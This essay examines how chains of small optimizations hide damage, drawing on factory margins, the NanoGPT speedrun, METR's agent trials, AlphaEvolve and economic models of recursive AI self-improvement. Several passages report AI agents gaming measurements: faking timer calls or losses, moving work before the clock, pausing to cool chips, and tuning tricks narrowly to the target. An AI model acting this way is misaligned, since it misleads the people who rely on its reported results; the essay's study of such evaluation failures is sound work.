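Suppose a part can bear three times its intended load, and a factory makes a series of changes that each save money and reduce the part's strength by 1%. The factory tests every version at the intended load. After 109 changes, the part can still bear 1.003 times that load, so every version has passed and the factory has recorded 109 successful savings. The next change makes the part fail. The earlier tests gave no warning because a pass-or-fail test at the intended load gives the same result whether the part can bear 3 times that load or 1.003 times.

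Parts also vary in strength. If one in a thousand starts with half the usual margin, those parts begin to fail after 41 changes, while the typical part is still about twice as strong as it needs to be. A factory that tests a dozen samples would probably miss them, but a customer with 100,000 parts would have about a hundred. The weakest rows in a memory module and the one processor in a thousand that makes silent errors are examples, which is partly why companies with very large fleets found those errors first.

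The slow loss of strength in this example is a case of extremal Goodhart. The factory could catch it cheaply by loading a few parts until they broke, which would show the breaking point falling from 3 to 2.7 times the intended load within the first ten changes. However, it would have to know which load to apply. Shipbuilders before 1943 tested the strength of steel but not its resistance to cracking in the cold.

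The processor leaks fit this account poorly. They arose because two useful techniques interacted in a way that nobody tested for, not because anyone gradually used up a margin of secrecy. Measuring either technique to its limits would not have revealed the interaction.

### Why most refinement did no such harm

The same industries made many other changes in these years, and most of their products worked. Shipbuilders intended Liberty ships to last five years, but many remained in service through the 1960s. Mitra and colleagues estimate that 99.5% of Google's processors have no hidden manufacturing defect. Customers also got much cheaper memory, and few would go back to the less dense chips of 2008 to avoid the problems that came with it.

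Gradual change can leave time to react. Disturbance errors in memory got worse over several chip generations, so the industry could add refreshes, counters and new standards while triggering the errors still took far more repeated accesses than ordinary programs make. Shipyards were similarly able to change hatches on hulls already under construction. If all memory had switched at once to cells that failed after nearby rows were opened a few hundred times, ordinary programs might have lost data before anyone understood why.

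Slow refinement helps only if someone is looking for faults, though, and two decades of it did not reveal the processor leaks. The number of changes made before a fault is discovered also matters. A factory that makes 100 changes a year and takes two years to notice a fault will have made 200 more changes by then. At 1,000 changes a year it will have made 2,000, and some of them will depend on the faulty one, as software and chip designs had come to depend on processors that guess. Faster refinement, whether by more engineers or by AI systems, would therefore need faster discovery of faults to be as safe.

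These cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often refinement does hidden damage. To estimate that, researchers would need to choose refinements without regard to how they turned out, then check each for properties that nobody tested at the time. Counting only the known cases could make damage look too common, because thousands of harmless changes are never studied, or too rare, because a flaw that takes twenty years to find would not yet appear in any count of chips designed since 2010.

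## Trials of AI agents on an already optimized training program

Cost records and factory logs seldom show how many changes people tried and rejected, or how much each successful one gained. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public programming contest to improve one small AI training program, provides more of this information because contestants publish every improvement with its code and the exact gain. Since late 2025, some of the improvements have come from AI agents, which write code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

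The task is to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 in the least time on a computer with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the size of the smallest GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training. A loss of 3.28 means, roughly, that the model gives the correct token a probability of 4%. Contestants may change almost anything else about the program.

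### Two years of small records

Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sorted the first 77 records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from. Changes that took little or moderate insight, such as a retuned setting or a newer software library, made the program about 21 times faster. Deeper ideas made it about 1.5 times faster again. One contributor gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library.

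Contestants also borrowed heavily, as solar manufacturers did from chipmakers. Ideas taken unchanged from papers and libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest for 1.6. The early records mostly caught up with published research, so much of the work behind them was done outside the contest.

After that the steps became small. From January 2025 to April 2026, about 60 changes cut the training time by 57%, and none gained more than 8%. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists each record since January 2025 with its gain, and about half of them cut the time by 1% or less. A record can bundle several changes, so the individual steps were often smaller than the listed gains.

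Some of these ideas proved useful outside the contest. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon, a rule contestants invented for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

### What a 1% gain costs a person

For a July 2026 study comparing agents with people, METR interviewed two contributors about how much work the human records had taken. The two had set 25 of the 82 records between them. They recalled about 142 hours of work on six records that together gained 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%.

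METR also had an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate how long a skilled engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 10 hours for each 1%, but they were too low for the six records METR could check. One contributor had spent 40 hours, much of it reading and experimenting, on a small change that the model estimated would take about seven hours. METR multiplied the estimates by 1.58 to match the interviews, raising the average to about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

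The figure leaves out earlier published research, time spent thinking about ideas in general, and computing costs, which were only $3,000 to $4,000 for each of the two contributors across all their records.

Most of the hours went into ideas that failed. One inventor tried about 30 ideas over three days to find one that gained 3.1%. Keeping one idea out of 30 is about five bits of selection, counting only the ideas the inventor tested.

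The cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same while the training time halved from three minutes to one and a half. METR found this surprising because, in models of random trial and error, good proposals become rarer as the product improves. The two contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved while fewer ideas remained to try. The cost could also have risen too slowly to notice. In chipmaking, each doubling has needed about 15% more research effort than the one before, and METR's estimates are far too rough to detect a 15% change over a single doubling.

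### Ten thousand dollars for each agent

METR then gave six AI models the program that set record 78 in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model, and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. Experiments used 70% to 90% of the money in most runs.

The recent starting point mattered because the models could recall improvements from the contest. In trial runs that started from a November 2024 record, Opus 4.7 explicitly tried to apply improvements that people had made after that date, so METR did not count those runs as evidence. The models showed no knowledge of records after number 78 when METR's researchers asked about them.

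Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster, as much as one or two typical human records. The older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 produced no speedup. A person working at METR's estimated rate would have made it about 4% faster for the same $10,000.

Agents did better by comparison when they had spent less. They found some easy gains quickly and then slowed down, while people seemed to keep improving the program at a steady price. METR used this to define an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would have achieved equal gains. If people pay h dollars for each 1%, and the agent has gained g(x) percent after spending x dollars, the horizon is the value of x at which

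g(x) = x/h

At smaller budgets the agent is the better buy, and at larger ones the person is. The four models that made real progress had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The figures for the two strongest depend heavily on what a 1% gain costs a person:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
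| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption moves the horizon by a factor of about 60 to 120, because an agent's gains flatten out and a small change in the slope of the human line moves the crossing point a long way. The $14,400 horizon is more than Opus 4.8 was allowed to spend, so at that human cost the agent would have been more cost-effective than humans for the entire trial. METR's researchers expect the ranking of the models to be more reliable than the dollar amounts.

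They also thought their own setup wasted money on experiments. A cheaper setup would lower the cost of each gain but, judging from the shape of the curves, would probably not raise the largest gain by much. Record 78 already included some changes made by AI agents, which may have left fewer improvements for other agents to find.

### Gains that were only noise

Training times vary between runs and between machines. One recent record-setter reran the previous record's program, which took 86.74 seconds instead of the official 86.10. That difference was larger than the 0.52 seconds the new record saved. The contest therefore times the old and new programs under the same conditions and subtracts the difference from the previous record's official time.

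An agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650, many of them combinations of the same few settings. If none had helped and each measurement had a typical error of 0.3%, the luckiest variant would still have looked about 0.9% faster, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's entire real gain.

Picking the version with the best measured result favors lucky runs, a bias called regressional Goodhart. New measurements remove the bias because the luck does not carry over. METR told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs each, and afterwards did at least 40 new runs of every version for which an agent had claimed progress. Averaging 40 runs cuts the random error to about a sixth of a single run's. All the progress that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had recorded during their trials disappeared in these new runs.

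### Gains fitted to the finish line

A change can speed up the program but be useless anywhere else, and repeated timing can't detect this. To check for such changes, METR asked the contest's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would be acceptable as contributions. The maintainer would have merged about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

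GPT-5.5's best-liked change reorganized how the computer feeds text to the chips, which saved about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had found a delay there by timing the steps of the training runs it launched. Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave a larger share of it to the final stage, in which the model being trained reads longer passages, for a gain of 0.6% to 0.8%. The maintainer called both good optimizations.

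One rejected change, by GPT-5.5, stopped updating a large part of the model once its loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which saved about 0.5%. Opus 4.8 saved a similar amount by letting training run past the end of its schedule and stopping at the first check where the loss had reached the target. Both tricks are reasonable in principle, and the maintainer saw some merit in freezing parts of a model late in training. But the agents had tuned them so closely to a loss of 3.28 on this one model that they would probably have needed retuning for a slightly different target.

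The contest measures how quickly a program reaches a validation loss of 3.28, but contributors also want methods that help to train other models. Methods that shorten the time usually help elsewhere too, which is why Muon spread. An agent that adjusts the last few steps before the target shortens the time without that wider benefit. GPT-5.5's half-percent improvement is an example of Goodhart's law despite its small size, because the agent found it by comparing hundreds of variants on the same measure.

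If reviewers had let everything through, brittle changes would have piled up. If a program gained 1% from each of 100 changes, half of them brittle, the contest would record a program 2.7 times as fast, but the methods would speed up another model only about 1.6 times. In METR's trial, the maintainer noticed the brittle changes by reading them, which is practical for ten changes and much harder for 650.

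METR had also blocked cruder ways to cheat. In early versions of the task, agents tried to call the timer themselves, report a loss they had not achieved, or start from an already trained model. METR moved the timer and the test into files the agents could not edit, and added a check that the model was untrained when the timer started.

### Records credited to AI agents

The official history credits four of the first 77 records jointly to an AI agent and a human. All four agents were built for research or optimization, not as general coding assistants.

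| Agent | Record | What changed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | 32 | How the eight chips share work, and gates on shortcuts through the model | 1.2% |
| Locus | 60 | A faster routine for computing the loss | 0.9% |
| Aster | 69 | How a routine reads memory | 0.5% |
| Station | 72 | The learning-rate schedule and passage length | 1.3% |

The four records set by AI agents together cut the training time by a little under 4%, and each saved about as much as a typical human record of the period. METR classed none of the four as a deep idea, but most human records weren't deep either, and four cases are too few to show a difference. While working on record 72, Station also found that compiled code had been ignoring one of the program's settings for months without anyone noticing.

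These successes are poor evidence of how efficient the agents were, because the agents' makers did not publish how many attempts failed, how much computing the agents used or how closely people directed them.

### Newer models on related contests

Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether leading models of 2025 could reproduce improvements that contestants had already published, and found that they struggled even with detailed hints. By the summer of 2026, newer models were finding improvements of their own on a related track of the speedrun, where contestants may change only the training rule and its settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins.

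In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, reported running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on this track for two weeks. After about 10,000 experiments, Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against the human record of 2,990 at the time. Its winning recipe relied heavily on methods that people had recently posted to the contest. When Prime Intellect required new ideas, neither model improved on its starting point. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing old ones, although one thorough round of removals alone saved about 20 steps.

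In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the test without internet access, running 18 models a total of 153 times. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes the trials, and *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results for each model. The agents started from a training program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry by then needed 2,600.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human entry | Experiments | Days |
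|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 185 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 963 | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 427 | 3.0 |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 811 | 8.7 |

GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's July study, ranked near the bottom. Prime Intellect continued only the more promising runs past the first day, which exaggerates the differences in the table, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 already led after 24 hours. Two runs of the same model typically ended that first day about 54 steps apart, so small gaps between models mean little.

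To claim a result, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starting points, and the average loss had to beat the target by a margin that would occur by chance about once in a thousand tries. The stronger agents were more careful about noise, the random variation between training runs. The noise estimate in Prime Intellect's instructions was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself. Weaker agents dropped a whole group of related ideas after one bad run. Stronger agents tested borderline changes three times and retried failed ideas after other parts of the training program had changed.

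No run produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, a 17% reduction, by combining and tuning techniques that resembled published ones. This is good evidence that an AI system can achieve a substantial gain through competent, ordinary changes, at least where each experiment is quick and has a numerical score. However, when no single change helped any longer, Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that improved the program together even though each made it worse alone. One such late test saved 31 steps. Searching over combinations weakens the argument that a process made of local choices will stay mild.

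Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes another contest, in which three models tried to shorten the training of a program that sorts small images into ten categories. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record. Fable 5, the same model as in the earlier contest, appeared to beat it by 22%. After Fulcrum's researchers removed the changes that only affected the measurement and timed the result 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds.

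The real gains came mainly from training on shrunken images first and full-size ones later, a standard trick in contests with larger images that nobody had published for this one. The false gains came from changes such as moving preparation work to before the clock started and resubmitting the same program in the hope of landing on a faster machine. One version paused for 60 untimed seconds to let the chip cool. In its notes, Fable 5 called only the real gains "genuine". Several of the false ones came right after it had reported its work complete and an automatic message had told it to keep improving. An agent that must keep finding improvements after real ones have become scarce is under the same pressure as a factory that has to meet a cost target every quarter.

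In the pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR tested how much the choice of model matters when people work with the models instead of leaving them alone. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that adapts an existing model to a new task. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR's July study, which found gains of 1% to 1.5%, did not include Fable 5. In Prime Intellect's trial, Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so the July gains probably understate what agents could do on the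 speedrun by the end of the year.

### Two large steps after eighty small ones

Until 2026, the speedrun record fell in small steps. A long series of records had brought the time down to 67.56 seconds when one entry that year cut it by 41%, to 39.9 seconds. That entry combined several changes, including less precise but faster arithmetic, a smaller model and a large table of short word sequences. In October, Brunborg cut the time by another 83%, to 6.7 seconds.

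Brunborg had noticed that the computer's ordinary processors, as opposed to its eight AI chips, were mostly idle. The new program uses them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens usually follow each sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The hints help most with phrases that are otherwise too rare for the model to learn. On passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*, which appear only a few times in the 37 billion tokens, a model without hints had a loss between 3.4 and 4.6, while Brunborg's had one below 0.2.

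The loss figure does not distinguish a model that has learned a phrase from one that looks it up. Looking up phrases is a sensible way to predict text, but the finished model needs the lookup table to reach the target, so the contest no longer measures what it did in 2024.

An 83% cut equals about 177 successive cuts of 1%. METR estimates that each 1% takes people 16 hours, so an 83% cut would have taken them about 2,800 hours this way. By comparison, METR estimates that all contributors spent roughly 1,650 hours on the first 82 records.

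## AI-made improvements in production and whether they speed up AI development

AI companies also use AI systems to improve software and chips that, unlike the speedrun's training program, they depend on. They publish some of the gains, and a few of these make it cheaper to train the next AI model, which may then find more improvements. If this loop is strong enough, a stream of ordinary improvements could accelerate AI progress.

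### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a system called AlphaEvolve that improves computer programs by varying and testing them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop with four steps:

1. AlphaEvolve assembles a prompt from promising programs in a database of earlier attempts.
2. Google's Gemini language models write new versions. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a stronger one supplies fewer but better ones.
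3. Automatic tests run each version and score it.
4. The database stores the scored versions and selects some of them for later prompts.

The loop resembles the model of a factory that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the cost, but the Gemini models have learned from code that people wrote, so their proposals are far better than random ones. The loop works only on problems where a computer can score the answer.

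AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a search procedure, which then found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% and improved on it in 20%.

### How a 23% speedup became a 1% saving

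Training a Gemini model involves multiplying very large grids of numbers, which computers do by dividing them into smaller blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them for one important operation. This made the operation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The total fell so little because the operation was a small part of the work. If an operation takes a share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the new total is

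1 − s + s/k

of the old one. With k = 1.23, a total of 0.99 requires s to be about 0.05, so the operation had taken roughly 5% of the training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have become only about 5% shorter. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

A 1% saving on a $100 million training run is worth $1 million. Google DeepMind says that engineers used to spend weeks on this kind of optimization, while AlphaEvolve needs days of automated experiments. Companies can therefore pursue gains that were previously too small to justify an expert's time.

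Another AlphaEvolve program helps assign jobs to the computers in Google's data centers. Without it, another 0.7% of the company's computing capacity would go to waste. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a routine inside most language models, by as much as 32.5%. Google DeepMind gave no figure for the speedup of a whole model, which can be many times smaller.

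### Chip design and chip factories

In 2025 AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit that Google's engineers had already optimized heavily. Google planned to include the change in an upcoming version of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly uses the system to optimize the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, called one of its circuit designs "counterintuitive yet efficient" and said that Google had built it into those chips.

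Google's engineers required the 2025 circuit to pass a check that it still computed correct results. Checks of that kind missed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which could leak data. Removing unused bits is unlikely to cause a similar leak. But when a design surprises engineers, their experience is less useful for guessing what else to test.

AlphaEvolve has also improved Google's software. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard, a task that had previously taken a team of people months. It reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%.

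Chip layout involves deciding where each block of circuits goes. Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a program trained by trial and error could arrange the large blocks in under six hours, while engineers took months. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the method, rebuilding parts that Google had not released. They found that simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, usually did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had skipped the program's training on earlier chips and used much less computing power than they had.

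AlphaEvolve improved the lithography software that Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, uses to calculate how light will print a pattern on a wafer. Google DeepMind says that the software now runs several times as fast and that Substrate can simulate much larger areas. These gains will lower the cost of a chip only if engineers use the larger simulations to print finer details or avoid defects, and Google DeepMind published no figures on either.

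### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a computer can confirm AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. For example, a short program can check every distance in its arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. But only Google can measure how much of its data-center capacity is idle or how long Gemini takes to train.

Google DeepMind also selected which results to publish. Its 2026 report collects AlphaEvolve's most significant successes but omits the number of problems the system failed to improve and the number of programs it tested for each success. The number of bits of selection behind a typical gain is therefore unknown.

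The gains also depend on how good the starting point was. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The logistics company FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, and Google DeepMind says those routes were already heavily optimized. Klarna's twofold gain probably means its program had more room for improvement than Google's own.

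### Whether AI companies are moving faster

Improvements to single operations don't show whether a company is progressing faster overall. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of that research.

According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. Between April and September, the share of code changes in which AI did about 75% or more of the work rose from 44% to 91%. But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

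Amdahl's law helps reconcile these figures. If writing code took up a third of a researcher's time and AI did all of it instantly, the researcher would finish projects 1.5 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the researcher had to correct the code, and smaller still if the project was mostly waiting for experiments to finish.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International gives no figure for its contribution. Other things were also changing. Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. In October, according to Decrypt's article "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...", Google had attributed the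 unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

Outside evaluators reached a different conclusion about Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

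The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed information that it thought could help competitors, so METR could not publish most of the internal evidence it found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removals and state its main conclusions, but readers have to rely on its judgment. It reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

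Surveying employees is a poor substitute for direct measurement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about the use of AI models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

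*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks how OpenAI's staff spend their time, how much they use AI agents, how many lines of code change and how many experiments they run. A company can double its lines of code without improving its models any faster, so OpenAI also tracks a capability index.

### Longer tasks and harder judgments

METR also measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) reported in January that this length had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Task length grows 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and 10-fold at the newer one.

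In March 2025, the best public models could complete tasks that take people about an hour. In November 2026, they could complete tasks of up to 27 hours, though this figure comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Long tasks are also hard to time. In the January version, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

Models do less well inside companies than these tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length of tasks models could complete was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work often has unclear goals and depends on other people's work, while tests come with instructions and answers a computer can check.

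METR included some tasks that require judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Inventing a research method seems to be harder for models than refining one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a new training technique as good as one from a paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, although the agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments.

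### When improvement feeds on itself

Economists use a simple equation to study whether research can accelerate its own progress. Let A be the level that a technology has reached, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and R the research effort. Then

improvement rate = R × A^(−β)

where the improvement rate is the percentage by which A grows each year. The constant β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β = 0, a given effort always buys the same percentage gain. If β = 0.5, each doubling of A reduces the gain from the same effort to 2^(−0.5), or about 71% of what it was.

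With a fixed research effort and β above 0, progress slows, and each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the previous one. But suppose that AI systems do the research and A measures how efficient their software is. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. The effort R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

improvement rate = constant × A^(1 − β)

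Progress now accelerates if β is below 1, stays steady if β equals 1 and slows if β is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before. Five doublings multiply the level by 32. If the first takes a year in every case, the others take:

| β | Research effort | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Fixed | 4 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | Grows with the level | 3 months | 2.8 years |
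| 1 | Fixed | 16 years | 31 years |
| 1 | Grows with the level | 1 year | 5 years |
| 1.5 | Fixed | 64 years | 98 years |
| 1.5 | Grows with the level | 4 years | 11 years |

The case with β = 0.5 and growing effort can't continue indefinitely. The doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months and so on, so infinitely many of them would fit into 41 months. Something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of computers, would have to stop the process, though many doublings could happen first.

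Chips had a β of only about 0.2, based on estimates by Bloom and colleagues, but chip progress did not accelerate in this way. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but companies still had to hire the engineers. A low β leads to acceleration only if the technology can do most of the research on itself.

The equation also changes how to interpret Google's finding of steady progress. If improvements were becoming harder to find, a fixed research effort would have produced slowing progress. Steady progress could therefore mean that AI contributed little, or that it contributed just enough to offset the growing difficulty. Google was also adding computing power, so we can't tell which from the steady rate alone.

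### Estimates of β for AI software

When progress is steady, β is the number of times research effort doubled divided by the number of times the technology's level doubled. For chips, effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so β is about 0.2. The same calculation for AI software needs an estimate of how fast the software improves.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model of the same ability. The estimates reviewed in an Epoch AI newsletter essay range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The essay's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

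The uncertainty in β follows directly. Suppose that research effort doubles 1.5 times a year, which is itself only an assumption:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Doublings a year | β |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 0.45 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 0.27 |

Progress would thus slow at one end of Epoch AI's range and accelerate sharply at the other. Published studies usually report the returns to research effort, which equal 1/β if twice as many researchers produce twice as much research. Their estimates fall both above and below 1, the level above which progress accelerates. Many of these estimates assume threefold progress a year and should roughly double if the true figure is tenfold.

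Several problems make software progress hard to measure. Companies rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each trend is based on only a few AI models. In one comparison, GPT-5 matched another company's model that had come out a month earlier while using about a fifth of the computing power. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million times, in a year. Some statistical models also assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. One critic calculated that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

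Little public data exists on the later stages of training, which have recently driven much of the progress. Companies may also train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look greater than it is. According to the essay, this warrants only slightly more skepticism, because some of the gains do carry over to other tasks.

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time was equal to a few days of the field's ordinary progress. Software efficiency rises 1% about every day and a half if it grows tenfold a year, and about every five days if it doubles. At the tenfold rate, a system would have to make hundreds of such improvements a year to account for all of the progress.

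### Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company's supply of chips stays fixed, a million AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists often describe such situations with a formula that combines two inputs:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here K is computing power and L is the amount of thinking that people and AI systems put into research. Both equal 1 today, so today's pace is also 1. The number ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the term with L shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) while K stays at 1.

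| ρ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

A study of American manufacturing implies a value of about −0.4. If the same value held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could not make progress six times as fast as it is now.

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives several reasons to doubt this conclusion. Manufacturing studies typically cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could increase the amount of thinking by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as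 fast if every employee of an AI company were as good as its best one.

Davidson also argues that research depends on the number of experiments, and that when software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A skeptic could object that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that more efficient software does not increase their number. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so companies can run fewer experiments of that size than ten years ago, yet progress has not slowed.

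This disagreement greatly affects what the growth equation predicts. Suppose ρ = 0, and thinking contributes one third of research effort and computing power two thirds. If the number of possible experiments is fixed, doubling the AI researchers raises total effort by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. Progress then accelerates only if β is below ⅓ instead of below 1, and in the table of estimates only fiftyfold yearly progress would meet that condition. If experiments become cheaper as fast as AI researchers do, both inputs double and the threshold returns to 1.

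One reader objected that the formula assumes computing power and thinking are in balance today. If AI research had only one slow researcher, the same formula would imply that billions of brilliant ones could speed it up only about fourfold, which is absurd. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so computing power would matter little at first and become a serious limit later. The essay estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain within a year despite this limit.

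### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. In training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's computing power to reach the same result, and in runs 30 times as large it needed 1/26. If the trend continued to 10²³ calculations, about the size of recent large training runs in the study, the Transformer would need less than 1/20,000 of the LSTM's computing power.

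Most of that advantage came from two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The other improvements studied contributed very little. Software progress in AI may therefore have come less from many small refinements than from a few large ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. An automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would miss much of this growth in value. It could also discard a good idea because small experiments showed no benefit, or adopt a bad one because they looked promising. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good at small scale but not at large scale.

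The evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 relies on extending the trend by a factor of 100,000. Some of the progress also came from better training data, which may not require larger training runs. Models kept improving during a year when training runs grew little.

The essay argues that limits on computing power will probably prevent runaway progress, but it gives a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year. Its range overlaps with Davidson's, although the two writers started from opposite sides of the argument.

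### Improving only what a laboratory can measure

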